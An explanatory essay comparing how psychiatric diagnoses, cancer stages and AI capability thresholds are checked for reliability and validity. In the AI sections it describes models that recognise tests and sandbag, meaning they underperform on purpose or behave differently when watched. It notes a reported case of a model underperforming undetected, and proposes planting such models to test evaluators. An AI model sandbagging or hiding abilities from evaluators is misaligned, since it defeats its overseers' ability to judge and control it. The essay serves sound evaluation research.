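The designers wanted each kappa to have a standard error below 0.1, which was hard to achieve for rare diagnoses. For a diagnosis that 5% of patients have, it could take 28 cases, and a centre would have to interview 560 randomly chosen patients to find them. So the centres sorted patients by their existing diagnosis or symptoms and drew extra patients from the rare groups, which meant that about 50 patients per group were enough. The analysts later weighted the results to match each clinic's mix of patients.

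*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the combined figures for five adult diagnoses, with each figure labeled according to the trials' own scale.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
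| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder was a newly proposed diagnosis for patients with some symptoms of both anxiety and depression. One clinician's diagnosis of the disorder gave no information about whether a second clinician would also diagnose it. The trials had enough patients to report agreement between clinicians for 23 adult and child diagnoses. On the trials' scale, agreement was good or very good for 14 of them, questionable for six and unacceptable for three.

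Agreement also varied between centres that used the same criteria. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder, a decline in thinking that falls short of dementia, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 in Los Angeles. The reliability of a diagnosis depends on the patients, the clinicians and the setting as well as the written definition.

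Depression is diagnosed from a fixed count of symptoms, so the clinicians must have disagreed about which symptoms the patient had or what explained them. *Part II* suggests that clinicians differed in how they diagnosed patients with several disorders at once, who were the majority at the Houston centre. One clinician might work through the checklist and record depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another might decide that PTSD accounted for everything and record only that. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three diagnoses. This is consistent with the kappa values at Houston, which were 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression.

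### The argument over 0.6

Before the results of the DSM-5 field trials came out, Helena Kraemer, a consultant to the task force who designed the trials, wrote that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that one between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who had chaired the DSM-IV task force, replied in *Two Fallacies Invalidate the DSM-5 Field Trials* (Psychiatric Times, 2012), also before the results, that psychiatrists had traditionally considered anything under 0.6 poor. He accused the designers of lowering the standard because they expected to miss it. When the results arrived, Frances called them a disgrace in HuffPost and wrote that earlier editions had required a minimum of about 0.6.

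Kraemer's defence was that the kappas from earlier trials overstated how well clinicians agree in practice, because those trials made agreement easier than it is in a clinic. Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* sets out the reasoning. In many older studies, two clinicians rated the same interview, which removed a large source of disagreement, since a patient may describe the same illness differently to different people or on different days. Some studies included only people who were obviously ill or obviously well, and some used experts in the disorder.

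*Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) supports this. It pooled 93 studies and found average kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for the main groups of disorders, well above most of the DSM-5 field trial results. But the difference in method does not affect every diagnosis equally. PTSD had the lowest kappa in the pooled studies, at 0.60, and one of the highest in the field trials.

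Separate interviews cannot explain the whole decline either. The DSM-III trials used separate interviews for about two-thirds of patients, yet reported a kappa of 0.81 for schizophrenia, compared with 0.46 for DSM-5. The older figures are uncertain, since many diagnoses had fewer than six patients and nobody calculated confidence intervals.

Frances was right that the standard had dropped. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, point out that leading researchers in the 1970s considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 trials labelled 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Frances was less convincing in blaming the low scores on careless writing in the new criteria, because the criteria for depression were the ones in DSM-IV, which Frances had overseen. Results for generalised anxiety also differed little between the old and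 new criteria.

Neither side's labels show how much a low kappa matters to a patient. Suppose clinicians diagnose depression in 30% of a clinic's patients, with a kappa of 0.28. A patient who gets the diagnosis from one clinician then has about a 50% chance of getting it from another, while a patient whom the first clinician does not diagnose has a 22% chance. Such a diagnosis might be good enough for deciding whom to see again next week, but it is a poor basis for choosing patients for a drug trial. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the results, concluded that a single interview may not be enough to diagnose depression and that clinicians should keep revising the diagnosis as they get to know the patient.

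### Disagreement over identical evidence

Some disagreement remains even when every assessor sees the same material. Boberg and colleagues sent written case histories to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30, using ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Two doctors given the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with many assessors, was 0.48. Doctors with 15 years' experience agreed with one another no better than beginners did.

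Among doctors who read the case of bipolar disorder, 94% chose the diagnosis the researchers had intended, compared with only 37% of those who read one of the schizophrenia cases. An average for a whole classification can therefore hide the fact that assessors apply some categories much more reliably than others.

Pathologists also disagree, even though they examine a physical specimen. They grade prostate cancer on the Gleason scale by judging how far the glands in the tumour have lost their normal structure. In *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (2001), ten specialists graded 46 biopsies. Each specialist's average agreement with the others ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

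General pathologists agreed less. Lane, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in a companion paper with the same main title, gave 38 biopsies to 41 general pathologists and found a kappa of 0.435. At least seven of the ten specialists had already agreed on each biopsy, so unusually ambiguous tumours do not explain the lower agreement.

Grades still differ when software assigns one of them. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* compared a grading program with specialist pathologists at two British hospitals, using a five-step version of the Gleason scale. The program matched the pathologist on 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital (kappa 0.51) and on 50 of 98 at the other (0.38). When the grades differed, the pathologist could review the case before signing the report. For one patient, the review raised the grade by one step. The hospital then did not offer him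 monitoring, which might have been an option at the lower grade, and he had his prostate removed.

### How one AI model can get two ratings

AI evaluators are more like psychiatrists than pathologists, because they have to draw out the behaviour before they can judge it. The evaluator writes the instructions, decides which tools the model may use and sets the number of attempts, and each choice can change the result. Two evaluators can therefore report different results for the same model and both be accurate. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on any one attempt, an evaluator who allows a single attempt will usually see it fail, while one who allows 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success.

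Two assessors may also reach different grades because they test the model differently. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work at the evaluation company Pattern Labs. An evaluator wants to know whether a model can discover security flaws, so the evaluator gives it flawed code and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting the flaw. The model may instead remember the solution if the task was in its training data, or look up the flaw if it has internet access. The evaluator can cut off the internet, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers are online. Three teams could make three different choices and reach different conclusions, each with a reasonable defence of its method.

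Assessors may also interpret the wording of a threshold differently. Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold for a model that helps an insider attack a power station or similar site. A model meets it if it can write malicious code that spreads through the network and has a high probability of escaping standard security software. An assessor has to decide which software is standard and what probability is high. If the code escapes detection in 85% of trials, an assessor who requires 80% will say the model is above the threshold, and one who requires 95% will say it is below. The word "significantly" in OpenAI's High threshold raises the same difficulty.

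Gekker and colleagues recommend settling such questions while designing the threshold. They want experts to be able to reach consensus on whether a result exceeds it, and they consider disputes at the design stage much less harmful than disputes over a finished assessment. This advice is sensible, but it is practitioners' guidance that they did not test experimentally. Psychiatry's experience suggests that it will not be enough. The criteria for depression specified an exact number of symptoms and had been in print for years before the field trials, but clinicians reached a kappa of only 0.28.

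A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging, or refuse a request that it would accept from an ordinary user. It could recognise the test from details that evaluators barely consider, such as an implausible company name or a network with no other traffic. Two teams may therefore see different behaviour if one convincingly imitates a real workplace and the other uses an obvious exercise. If both use obvious exercises, they may agree on the wrong grade.

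Kappa cannot detect that second kind of failure because it measures only whether the assessors agree with each other. Frances made this point about psychiatry: "human beings often agree very well on things that are dead wrong". Patients can mislead a clinician, but they rarely study the questions in advance or change as a result of earlier interviews. Developers train new models on large amounts of text, which can include published tests and discussions of how evaluators work, so a test that worked on one model may work less well on its successor.

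### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

A single assessor may be unable to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it admitted that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. It judged that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to settle the question.

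Anthropic gave biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high, though, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to someone building a weapon. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

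The quick tests had helped rule out danger, because a model that failed them was probably safe in that respect. Once every new model passes, the tests no longer distinguish between models, and evaluators need harder tests that more closely resemble the real task.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed the threshold. OpenAI did something similar when it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. How assessors handle such uncertainty also affects whether they agree. If one counts a model as above the threshold unless the evidence rules that out, and another counts it as below until the evidence proves otherwise, they will disagree about every model in the zone of ambiguity, even if they interpret the same test results identically. A threshold therefore needs to specify which grade to assign in cases of doubt.

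Anthropic also said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. But it could make only a weak case to them, it said, because it was unsure whether its own models had crossed one.

### A field trial for capability levels

The DSM-5 trials provide a workable plan for measuring how well AI evaluators agree. The organisers would choose one published threshold and give each model to two teams that had not helped develop it. Each team would have the same budget and access to the model, and would design its own tests, as it would in ordinary work. It would then judge the model against the threshold without seeing the other team's results. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold for AI research shows that independent assessors can differ, but a single dispute cannot show how often they do.

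Two psychiatrists may disagree because the patient felt better by the second interview, or answered differently after thinking about the first. AI evaluators could avoid this source of disagreement, because the organisers of a trial can give both teams identical copies of a model with no memory of any earlier test.

They could also find out where the disagreement arises. After grading the model, the teams would exchange their complete records, and each would grade it again from the other's record. If two teams agree when they read the same record but disagree when they run their own tests, the disagreement comes from the testing. If they disagree about the same record, the threshold probably needs clearer wording or a clearer rule for doubtful cases.

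The choice of models would largely determine the result. A trial that mixed weak older chatbots with the most powerful new systems would produce a high kappa because assessors easily agree on extreme cases. Kraemer distrusted studies of the obviously ill and the obviously well for the same reason. Most of the models should therefore be close to the threshold. The teams should also be free to answer "undetermined". Psychiatric researchers once had an "undiagnosed" category, which encouraged clinicians to see a patient again when the first symptoms were unclear.

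It would be hard to find enough models. If half of them are above the threshold and the true kappa is 0.6, the standard error is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of models. With 20 models it is about 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95, which spans "questionable" to better than "very good" on the DSM-5 scale. The organisers would need more than 64 models to match the precision of the DSM-5 trials. They could include older models and versions with different tools, but versions of one model are not independent cases, so each would add less information than a different model would.

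A cheaper trial could copy Boberg and colleagues, who used few cases and many assessors. The organisers would write up perhaps nine evaluations in full, remove the names of the models, and send two at random to each of several hundred experts. This would show how consistently experts interpret a threshold, but not whether they would have obtained the same evidence themselves, which depends on prompting, tools and test awareness.

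To test whether the teams can detect hidden abilities, the organisers could include some models whose true level they already know. They could instruct or train a capable model to fail dangerous tasks whenever it seems to be under test, and see whether either team notices. OpenAI has found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, so a team's verdict of "below" would be hard to trust unless the team could catch at least some of these planted cases.

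## Whether the grades predict outcomes

A staging system is reliable if doctors consistently agree on a patient's stage, but it helps with prognosis only if patients in different stages fare differently. Oncologists can check this because they usually learn who died and when. Psychiatrists have no single outcome to check against, and AI evaluators are still working out which outcome to use.

### Four tests of a staging system

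Survival should fall at each step from stage I to stage IV. Patients in the same stage should have about the same survival, even if their combinations of T, N and M differ. The difference in survival between neighbouring stages should be large enough to matter. All of this should also hold for patients whose records the committee did not use, because a scheme fitted to one set of patients will usually perform well on that set.

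These aims conflict because creating more stages can make each one more uniform, but neighbouring stages then differ less and each contains fewer patients. *A comparison of published head and neck stage groupings in carcinomas* (Groome, Schulze and colleagues, 2001) compared the official fifth-edition stages for mouth cancer with seven rival schemes, using data from 556 Norwegian patients. It scored each scheme on how uniform its stages were, how much the stages differed, how well they predicted cure and how evenly they divided the patients. A different scheme came first on each criterion, and the scheme with the best total came first on none. The official stages had the worst total, 6.50 on a scale from 0 (best) to 7. Groome and colleagues note that the UICC and the AJCC had defined those stages without analysing data, whereas the inventors of all seven rivals had used some data.

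### The concordance index

Researchers often sum up a system's performance in one number, the concordance index. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* defines it as the probability that, of two patients picked at random, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. In a staging system, that means the higher stage. Many patients share a stage, and the version of the index in *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* counts a tie as half a success.

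Take four patients:

| Patient | Stage | Died after |
|---|---|---|
| A | I | 6 years |
| B | II | 2 years |
| C | II | 4 years |
| D | III | 3 years |

The four patients make six pairs. In four of them (A and B, A and C, A and D, C and D), the patient with the higher stage died first, so each pair counts as one. B and C share a stage, so that pair counts as half. B died before D despite having the lower stage, so that pair counts as zero. The index is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

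Studies often end while some patients are still alive. Suppose patient A moved abroad after three and a half years and the hospital lost touch. A outlived B and D, but nobody knows whether A outlived C, who died after four years. The analyst drops the pair of A and C, and the index becomes 3.5 / 5, or 0.70.

Real staging systems do worse than this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the 7th and 8th editions of the AJCC/UICC TNM staging*, tested the lung cancer stages on a US national database. For patients staged before surgery, the index was 0.617 under the seventh edition and 0.624 under the eighth. Predicting from stage which of two patients will die first is therefore right about 62% of the time, and a complete revision raised this by less than one percentage point.

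Son and colleagues report a higher index at their Korean hospital, 0.778 for the eighth edition and 0.779 for the ninth. But their model also used age, sex, smoking history and several other predictors, so stage alone does not explain the higher index.

The index depends only on the order in which patients die. If a new drug doubled everyone's survival, the index would stay the same, although every prognosis based on the old figures would be wrong. A serious error in a small stage can also have little effect on the index, because few pairs involve patients from that stage.

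### When the higher stage does better

The best-known example of stages in the wrong order is in colon cancer. The sixth edition of the staging rules, published in 2002, split stage II into two substages and stage III into three. *Colon Cancer Survival Rates With the New American Joint Committee on Cancer* (O'Connell, Maggard and Ko, 2004) applied the old and new rules to 119,363 American patients diagnosed between 1991 and 2000.

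| Fifth edition | Alive after 5 years | Sixth edition | Alive after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 93.2% | I | 93.2% |
| II | 82.5% | IIA | 84.7% |
| | | IIB | 72.2% |
| III | 59.5% | IIIA | 83.4% |
| | | IIIB | 64.1% |
| | | IIIC | 44.3% |
| IV | 8.1% | IV | 8.1% |

The old stages were in the right order by average outcome. The new ones distinguished patients more finely, but stage IIIA patients did better than stage IIB patients by 11 percentage points. The old system had also put the first group in a higher stage than the second, but the averages for stages II and III didn't show the problem.

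A stage IIB tumour had broken through the outer surface of the bowel or grown into a neighbouring organ, but had not reached the lymph nodes. A stage IIIA tumour was shallower and had reached one to three nodes. Among patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs, the grouping rule gave everyone with affected nodes a higher stage than anyone without them, however deep the tumour.

O'Connell and colleagues suggested that the inversion arose because doctors gave chemotherapy to stage III patients but generally not to stage II patients. If that were the whole explanation, the stages might have been in the right order for untreated patients, and giving chemotherapy only to those diagnosed with stage III would have reversed that order.

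*Poor survival in stage IIB/C (T4N0) compared to stage IIIA* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 34,999 patients. By then the seventh edition had split stage IIB into IIB and IIC. The database recorded which patients received chemotherapy and how many lymph nodes the surgeon removed. The number of nodes matters because a pathologist who examines only a few can miss a cancerous one and put a stage III patient in stage II.

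Stage IIB and IIC patients died at 1.76 times the rate of stage IIIA patients. Adjusting for chemotherapy and node counts reduced this to 1.51, so the two factors explained about a third of the excess. Even among patients who had chemotherapy, 84.1% of those in stage IIIA survived five years, compared with 70.8% of those in IIB or IIC who had also had at least 12 nodes removed. Chu and colleagues conclude that the deeper tumours may be more aggressive. If so, the grouping rule is wrong. Li, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Re-Evaluation of the Survival Paradox Between Stage IIB/IIC and Stage IIIA*, also found worse survival in stages IIB and IIC than in IIIA among 9,227 patients diagnosed between 2010 and 2015.

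The evidence for an inversion in tumours of the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, is much weaker. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A single-center external validation and refinement of the 9th TNM staging system*, restaged 540 patients from one Beijing hospital. Stage IIIA patients did better than stage II patients, and survival in stage IIIB fell below survival in stage IV after six years. But only 59 patients died during the study, and stage IIIA had only 23 patients. In 17 of them, the tumour had grown into a large vein that surgeons can deal with fairly easily.

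Zhao and colleagues proposed moving those 17 patients to stage II and redrawing several other boundaries. The revised stages were in the right order, but the researchers tested the changes only on the same 540 patients whose results had prompted them. One proposal, to move some patients out of stage IV, was based on eight people, three of whom had died. The revised system ranked patients about as well as the original, so correcting the inversion had little effect on summary measures such as the concordance index.

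Imprecise measurement can also reverse the expected order of two categories. In the American lung cancer data, patients whose tumours measured up to 1 centimetre before surgery lived for a median of 12.3 months, while those with tumours of 1 to 2 centimetres lived for 14.7. When pathologists measured the tumours after surgery, patients with the smaller tumours lived longer, at 117.8 months compared with 99.1. Survival was much longer in this second comparison partly because it included only patients well enough for surgery. Yang and colleagues suggest that doctors cannot measure very small tumours precisely enough before surgery to tell the two categories apart.

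### Testing the ninth edition on other patients

A similar problem had kept the finer lymph node categories optional in the eighth edition. Rami-Porta reports that the five proposed categories formed four groups with different survival in patients who had surgery, but not in patients staged before surgery.

The ninth edition adopted the simpler split into N2a (one affected node station) and N2b (several). In *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Lung Cancer Staging*, Rami-Porta, Nishimura and colleagues checked the resulting stages on 76,518 patients and found that survival fell consistently from each stage to the next. Because those patients came from the committee's own database, patients from independent hospitals provide a harder test.

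*Prognostic impact of stage reclassification and N2 subclassification in the ninth edition* adds data on 529 scan-staged patients from two Turkish hospitals and gathers figures from earlier studies. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if N2a and N2b patients had the same survival.

| Patients | N2a, alive after 5 years | N2b, alive after 5 years | p-value |
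|---|---|---|---|
| International database, staged before surgery | 42% | 31% | below 0.001 |
| International database, staged after surgery | 51% | 40% | below 0.001 |
| Son and colleagues, after surgery | 63.6% | 53.1% | 0.128 |
| Nakao and colleagues, after surgery | 63.3% | 56.3% | 0.083 |
| Turkish hospitals, staged by scan | 50.0% | 33.7% | 0.20 |

None of the three independent studies confirmed the split at the usual 0.05 significance level. Yet N2a patients did better in every row, and the largest difference was in the Turkish hospitals, which had only 149 N2 patients. These studies were probably too small to detect a real difference. The Porto result is less encouraging, because *Out with the old* (Ferreira, Campos and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in median survival, with 74 weeks for N2a and 71 for N2b.

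The independent studies also tested whether the committee had moved patients to the right stages. The Turkish study reports that T1N2a patients, who moved from stage IIIA to IIB, did significantly worse than other IIB patients. But its stage totals imply that only seven patients moved. Sassorossi, Chiappetta and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the 9th Edition of the TNM Classification*, found something similar among surgical patients in Italy and France. After three years, 42.8% of T1N2a patients were free of recurrence, compared with 78.4% of T2N1 patients in the same stage.

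Sassorossi and colleagues still judged the move appropriate because overall survival did not differ significantly between the two groups. Survival also did not differ significantly among stages IIB, IIIA and IIIB, although recurrence did. About three-quarters of the enrolled patients were still alive at the last follow-up, so it may have been too early to compare survival.

The ninth edition moved T1N1 patients from IIB to IIA. Cai and colleagues found that 50.7% of these patients were alive after five years, compared with 55.1% of other IIA patients and 48.1% of IIB patients. But 56.8% of the T1N1 patients had received chemotherapy, compared with only 26.0% of the other IIA patients. After adjusting for chemotherapy, age and other predictors, Cai and colleagues found that T1N1 patients died at 1.33 times the rate of other IIA patients, and at about the same rate as IIB patients.

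A patient asking about prognosis needs the unadjusted figure, because it describes what happens under the treatment doctors actually give, while a researcher asking how aggressive the cancer is needs the adjusted one. A stage can predict outcomes before adjustment but not after, or the reverse.

The clearest problem at the Porto hospital was that survival differed more within stage IVB, which the committee had left undivided, than between stages IVA and IVB. Ferreira and colleagues found that patients with multiple distant metastases survived a median of 68 weeks if one organ system was affected and 25 weeks if several were. Survival did not differ significantly between stages IVA and IVB.

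### Validators for psychiatric diagnoses

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed a way to validate a diagnosis when no laboratory test could settle it. They told researchers to describe the symptoms, carry out laboratory studies, exclude patients with other disorders, follow patients over time and look for illness in their relatives. When they applied this method to schizophrenia, they found that patients who recovered well tended to have relatives with mood disorders, while those who did badly tended to have relatives with schizophrenia. They concluded that the patients who recovered had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia.

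Psychiatrists later reduced the list to four validators: symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. Course of illness is the one most similar to survival as a measure in cancer. A diagnosis gains support when several validators separate the same group of patients from everyone else.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain in *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that the committee planning the next DSM has largely ignored this kind of evidence. They count 14 validated diagnoses in the research criteria of the 1970s and 292 diagnoses in DSM-III, and call the other 278 invalid. The leaders of DSM-III had argued that clear definitions would let later researchers test and correct the diagnoses. Ghaemi and Ruffalo respond that the leaders of DSM-IV and DSM-5 refused to make major changes.

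Ghaemi and Ruffalo have a point about the lack of correction, but "invalid" is too strong. Some of the 278 diagnoses may describe real disorders that nobody had studied properly. Validators can also disagree. For example, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share much of their genetic risk but usually take different courses. Ghaemi and Ruffalo want to avoid relying on expert judgement, but they give no rule for weighing one validator against another, so experts would still have to use their judgement.

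### Staging psychosis

In 2006 the Australian psychiatrist Patrick McGorry and colleagues proposed staging mental illness the way oncologists stage cancer. At stage 0, a person has a raised risk but no symptoms. Stage 1a covers mild or vague symptoms, and stage 1b covers more definite symptoms that fall short of a full disorder. Stage 2 is the first full episode, stage 3 covers incomplete recovery and relapse, and stage 4 is severe and persistent illness. McGorry expected treatment at the earlier stages to be safer and more effective.

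Psychiatrists have studied the step from 1b to 2 most closely for psychosis, in which people have hallucinations or delusions. Clinics classify a young person as at ultra-high risk if, for example, they have weak or brief psychotic symptoms, or a family history combined with a marked decline in how they function. Alison Yung and colleagues followed 49 such people in Melbourne and reported in 2003 that about 41% developed psychosis within a year.

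Later figures are lower than the original Melbourne one. Paolo Fusar-Poli and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2012 and found that 22% of patients had developed psychosis after one year and 36% after three. In a larger analysis in 2021, Gonzalo Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found rates of 15% and 25%. Clinics may have begun to see people earlier or to accept people at lower risk, and treatment may have prevented some cases. A clinic that quoted the Melbourne figure today would frighten many patients unnecessarily.

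The category does separate people at higher and lower risk. In another pooled analysis, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2015) found that among people who had sought help at these clinics, about 26% of those who met the criteria developed psychosis within roughly three years, compared with fewer than 2% of those who did not. But most people at stage 1b did not reach stage 2 in that time, so the word "stage" may be misleading for them because it suggests an illness already under way.

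Transition to psychosis is also less independent of the staging than death is in cancer. Clinics record a transition when psychotic symptoms have stayed above a set severity and frequency for about a week, often using the same interview that placed the person at stage 1b. Someone just below the threshold can therefore be recorded as having transitioned after getting only slightly worse.

### What could replace survival for AI

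For a descriptive scale such as the Levels of AGI, the natural outcome to predict is performance at real work. If the levels are valid, Level 3 systems should do better than Level 2 systems at jobs not used in the rating. For a capability threshold, the relevant outcome is harm that someone could not have caused without the model. Researchers cannot wait for severe harm, so they run experiments that stop well short of it.

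In an uplift trial, organisers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Assessors score the work without knowing who had the model. In early 2024 OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a trial on biological risks, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported a clearer advantage in a trial that used a stronger model and a written planning task.

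Oncologists would call a good score on a written plan a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours because this is faster than measuring survival, but some drugs that shrink tumours do not help patients live longer. Similarly, a volunteer who writes a better plan might still be unable to carry it out.

Most uplift trials also test only one model. To validate a threshold, the organisers would need to repeat the same task with models below, near and above it. If the threshold is in a useful place, the volunteers' advantage should be clearly larger with the models above it.

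Anthropic found that stronger models were already available by the time its long laboratory trial finished, so such a trial is a poor way to decide how to release a particular model. The delay matters less for validating the threshold, because a result for a retired model still shows what a model of that ability can help people do. Cancer researchers also work with old cases, and half of the thymus patients in Beijing had been followed for more than seven years. But tumours of the same size and extent are likely to behave similarly from one decade to the next, while an AI model can become more useful when people get better tools or learn to write better prompts.

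Incident records come closer to real outcomes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, lists cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Cancer registries try to record every case in their area and then find out who died. Incident databases have no similar record of everyone at risk, because nobody knows how many times people used a system without harm. Suppose one model has 100 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and another has 10 in a million. The second model has fewer incidents but a rate 100 times higher. Many reports also do not identify the exact model, so researchers cannot match the harm to a capability level.

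Safeguards complicate comparisons of harm between capability levels, as chemotherapy complicated comparisons of survival between colon cancer stages. If developers put strong safeguards on their most capable models, those models may cause less harm than weaker models with poor safeguards. Someone who looked only at incidents might conclude that the levels were in the wrong order.

### Too few models and too few catastrophes

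The concordance index uses only pairs in which at least one case has had the outcome. If none of 40 leading models has caused a catastrophe, there are no usable pairs and the index cannot be calculated. After one catastrophe, there would be at most 39 usable pairs, all involving the model that caused it.

An absence of catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If 40 independent models have caused none, the risk per model could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. The true uncertainty is greater, because models from one developer share methods and training data, and a model may cause harm later.

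Suppose a threshold works well, so that models above it have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and models below it have a 1% chance. With 20 models on each side, there is a 29% chance that no catastrophe happens. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 280 models on each side and would have to let about 17 catastrophes happen. No responsible developer would continue such a study, so thresholds for the most severe harms can't be validated the way oncologists validate cancer stages.

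Researchers can still check parts of a scheme, because 40 models make 780 pairs for comparing tests, even though they are too few for counting catastrophes. An evaluator could give every model a quick test and a long, realistic exercise, then calculate an index of how often the model with the higher quick-test score did better in the exercise, counting ties as half. The index would also show when a quick test had stopped distinguishing between models. If every new model passed, every pair of them would be tied and their index would fall to 0.5. Anthropic's quick biology tests were approaching that point. The comparison has the same weakness as using transition to psychosis as an outcome, since the realistic exercise is itself a test and might miss the same things as the quick one.

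Evaluators can measure a model's ability separately from its safeguards by giving volunteers in an uplift trial a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A second trial with the safeguards on would measure how much difference they make.

Google's lower tier of thresholds, for significant but not severe harm, might be easier to validate than its Critical Capability Levels because less severe harms are common enough to count. Researchers could compare rates of successful fraud or computer intrusion between models above and below a threshold, as long as developers disclosed how much people used each model. The results might not extend to catastrophes, because a model can help thousands of petty criminals without being able to help anyone attack a power grid.

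Before they release a model, developers could also write down what each threshold predicts. A developer that places a model below a cyber threshold might predict that professional testers, given six months and a fixed budget, will be unable to use the model to break into a realistic copy of a company's network. If the testers succeed, either the threshold or the assessment was wrong.

Ruffalo has proposed that the next DSM rank its diagnoses by how much evidence supports them. AI developers could rank their capability thresholds the same way, so that regulators could tell which ones had support from trials and which rested mainly on expert judgement.

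## How revisions are proposed, approved and numbered

Oncologists have for decades had a standing procedure for proposing and approving new rules when a stage predicts outcomes badly. Psychiatrists adopted a standing procedure for revising diagnoses about ten years ago. AI developers rewrite their own policies when they see a need, and nobody has clear responsibility for revising the Levels of AGI.

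### How a staging rule changes

The UICC still decides most changes by expert consensus, but it has built a procedure to bring more evidence into the discussion. It runs a literature watch for new research suggesting that the rules need to change, and it puts every proposal through a standardised review with help from panels of experts on particular cancers.

The IASLC, which is separate from the UICC, published its analyses and proposals for changing lung cancer staging and submitted them to the UICC and the AJCC. Other researchers could therefore see the evidence for splitting N2 before doctors had to use the split. However, the groups that propose and approve changes are not fully independent of each other. According to UICC's *TNM Committee advances 9th edition staging revisions* (2025), the committee that finalised the ninth edition included representatives of the IASLC, the AJCC, the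 World Health Organization and the international association of cancer registries. One of its two chairs, Liesbet Van Eycken, directs the Belgian Cancer Registry. Registry staff have to apply a new rule to every case, so they are well placed to object if it depends on information that hospitals don't record.

For most of the system's history, approved changes waited for the next numbered edition. The UICC published its editions five to ten years apart, and registries could count on the same definitions in between. The AJCC also gave its users notice, as each of its first seven manuals took effect the year after publication, according to the dates in the American College of Surgeons' *Cancer Staging System Products*. The AJCC published the eighth in 2016 but postponed its use in the United States until January 2018 so that hospitals and software companies could prepare.

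The AJCC sorts corrections to the eighth edition of its staging manual into four classes. A critical change affects the TNM categories, the criteria or the stage groups, so it can alter a patient's stage. The other three classes cover corrections to the codes for tumour types and locations, clarifications, and omissions that do not affect staging. A registrar can therefore see at once whether a correction might require restaging old cases.

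### From editions to yearly versions

Regular editions make figures comparable over time, but they delay better rules. If researchers showed in the second year of a seven-year cycle that two stages were in the wrong order, doctors would go on using them for five more years. Frederick Greene, a surgeon and former chair of the AJCC, told the medical news service Healio (2019) that a new edition every five or six years "could be an artificial schedule" when cancer treatment was changing so quickly. He suggested rolling updates over the internet, and the AJCC's board was about to discuss the idea.

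According to the American College of Surgeons' *AJCC Version 9 Cancer Staging System*, the AJCC now updates its rules one type of cancer at a time, and each update takes effect on the January 1 after its release. The eighth edition remains in force for every cancer that has no update yet. The first update, for cervical cancer, took effect in January 2021. According to a presentation by the American College of Surgeons (2024), the AJCC now updates about five cancers a year, instead of publishing a book every five to seven years.

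Under the old system, a registry that followed cancer rates for seven years might have one break in its figures, affecting many cancers at once. At five updates a year, it would have about 35 breaks, each affecting one cancer. Someone studying only cervical cancer has no more breaks than before and gets better rules sooner, but someone comparing all cancers between 2020 and 2027 has to check which rules applied to each cancer in each year. The AJCC publishes a table for this purpose. In the 2026 table, for example, salivary gland cancers have moved to Version 9 while mouth cancers are still on the eighth edition.

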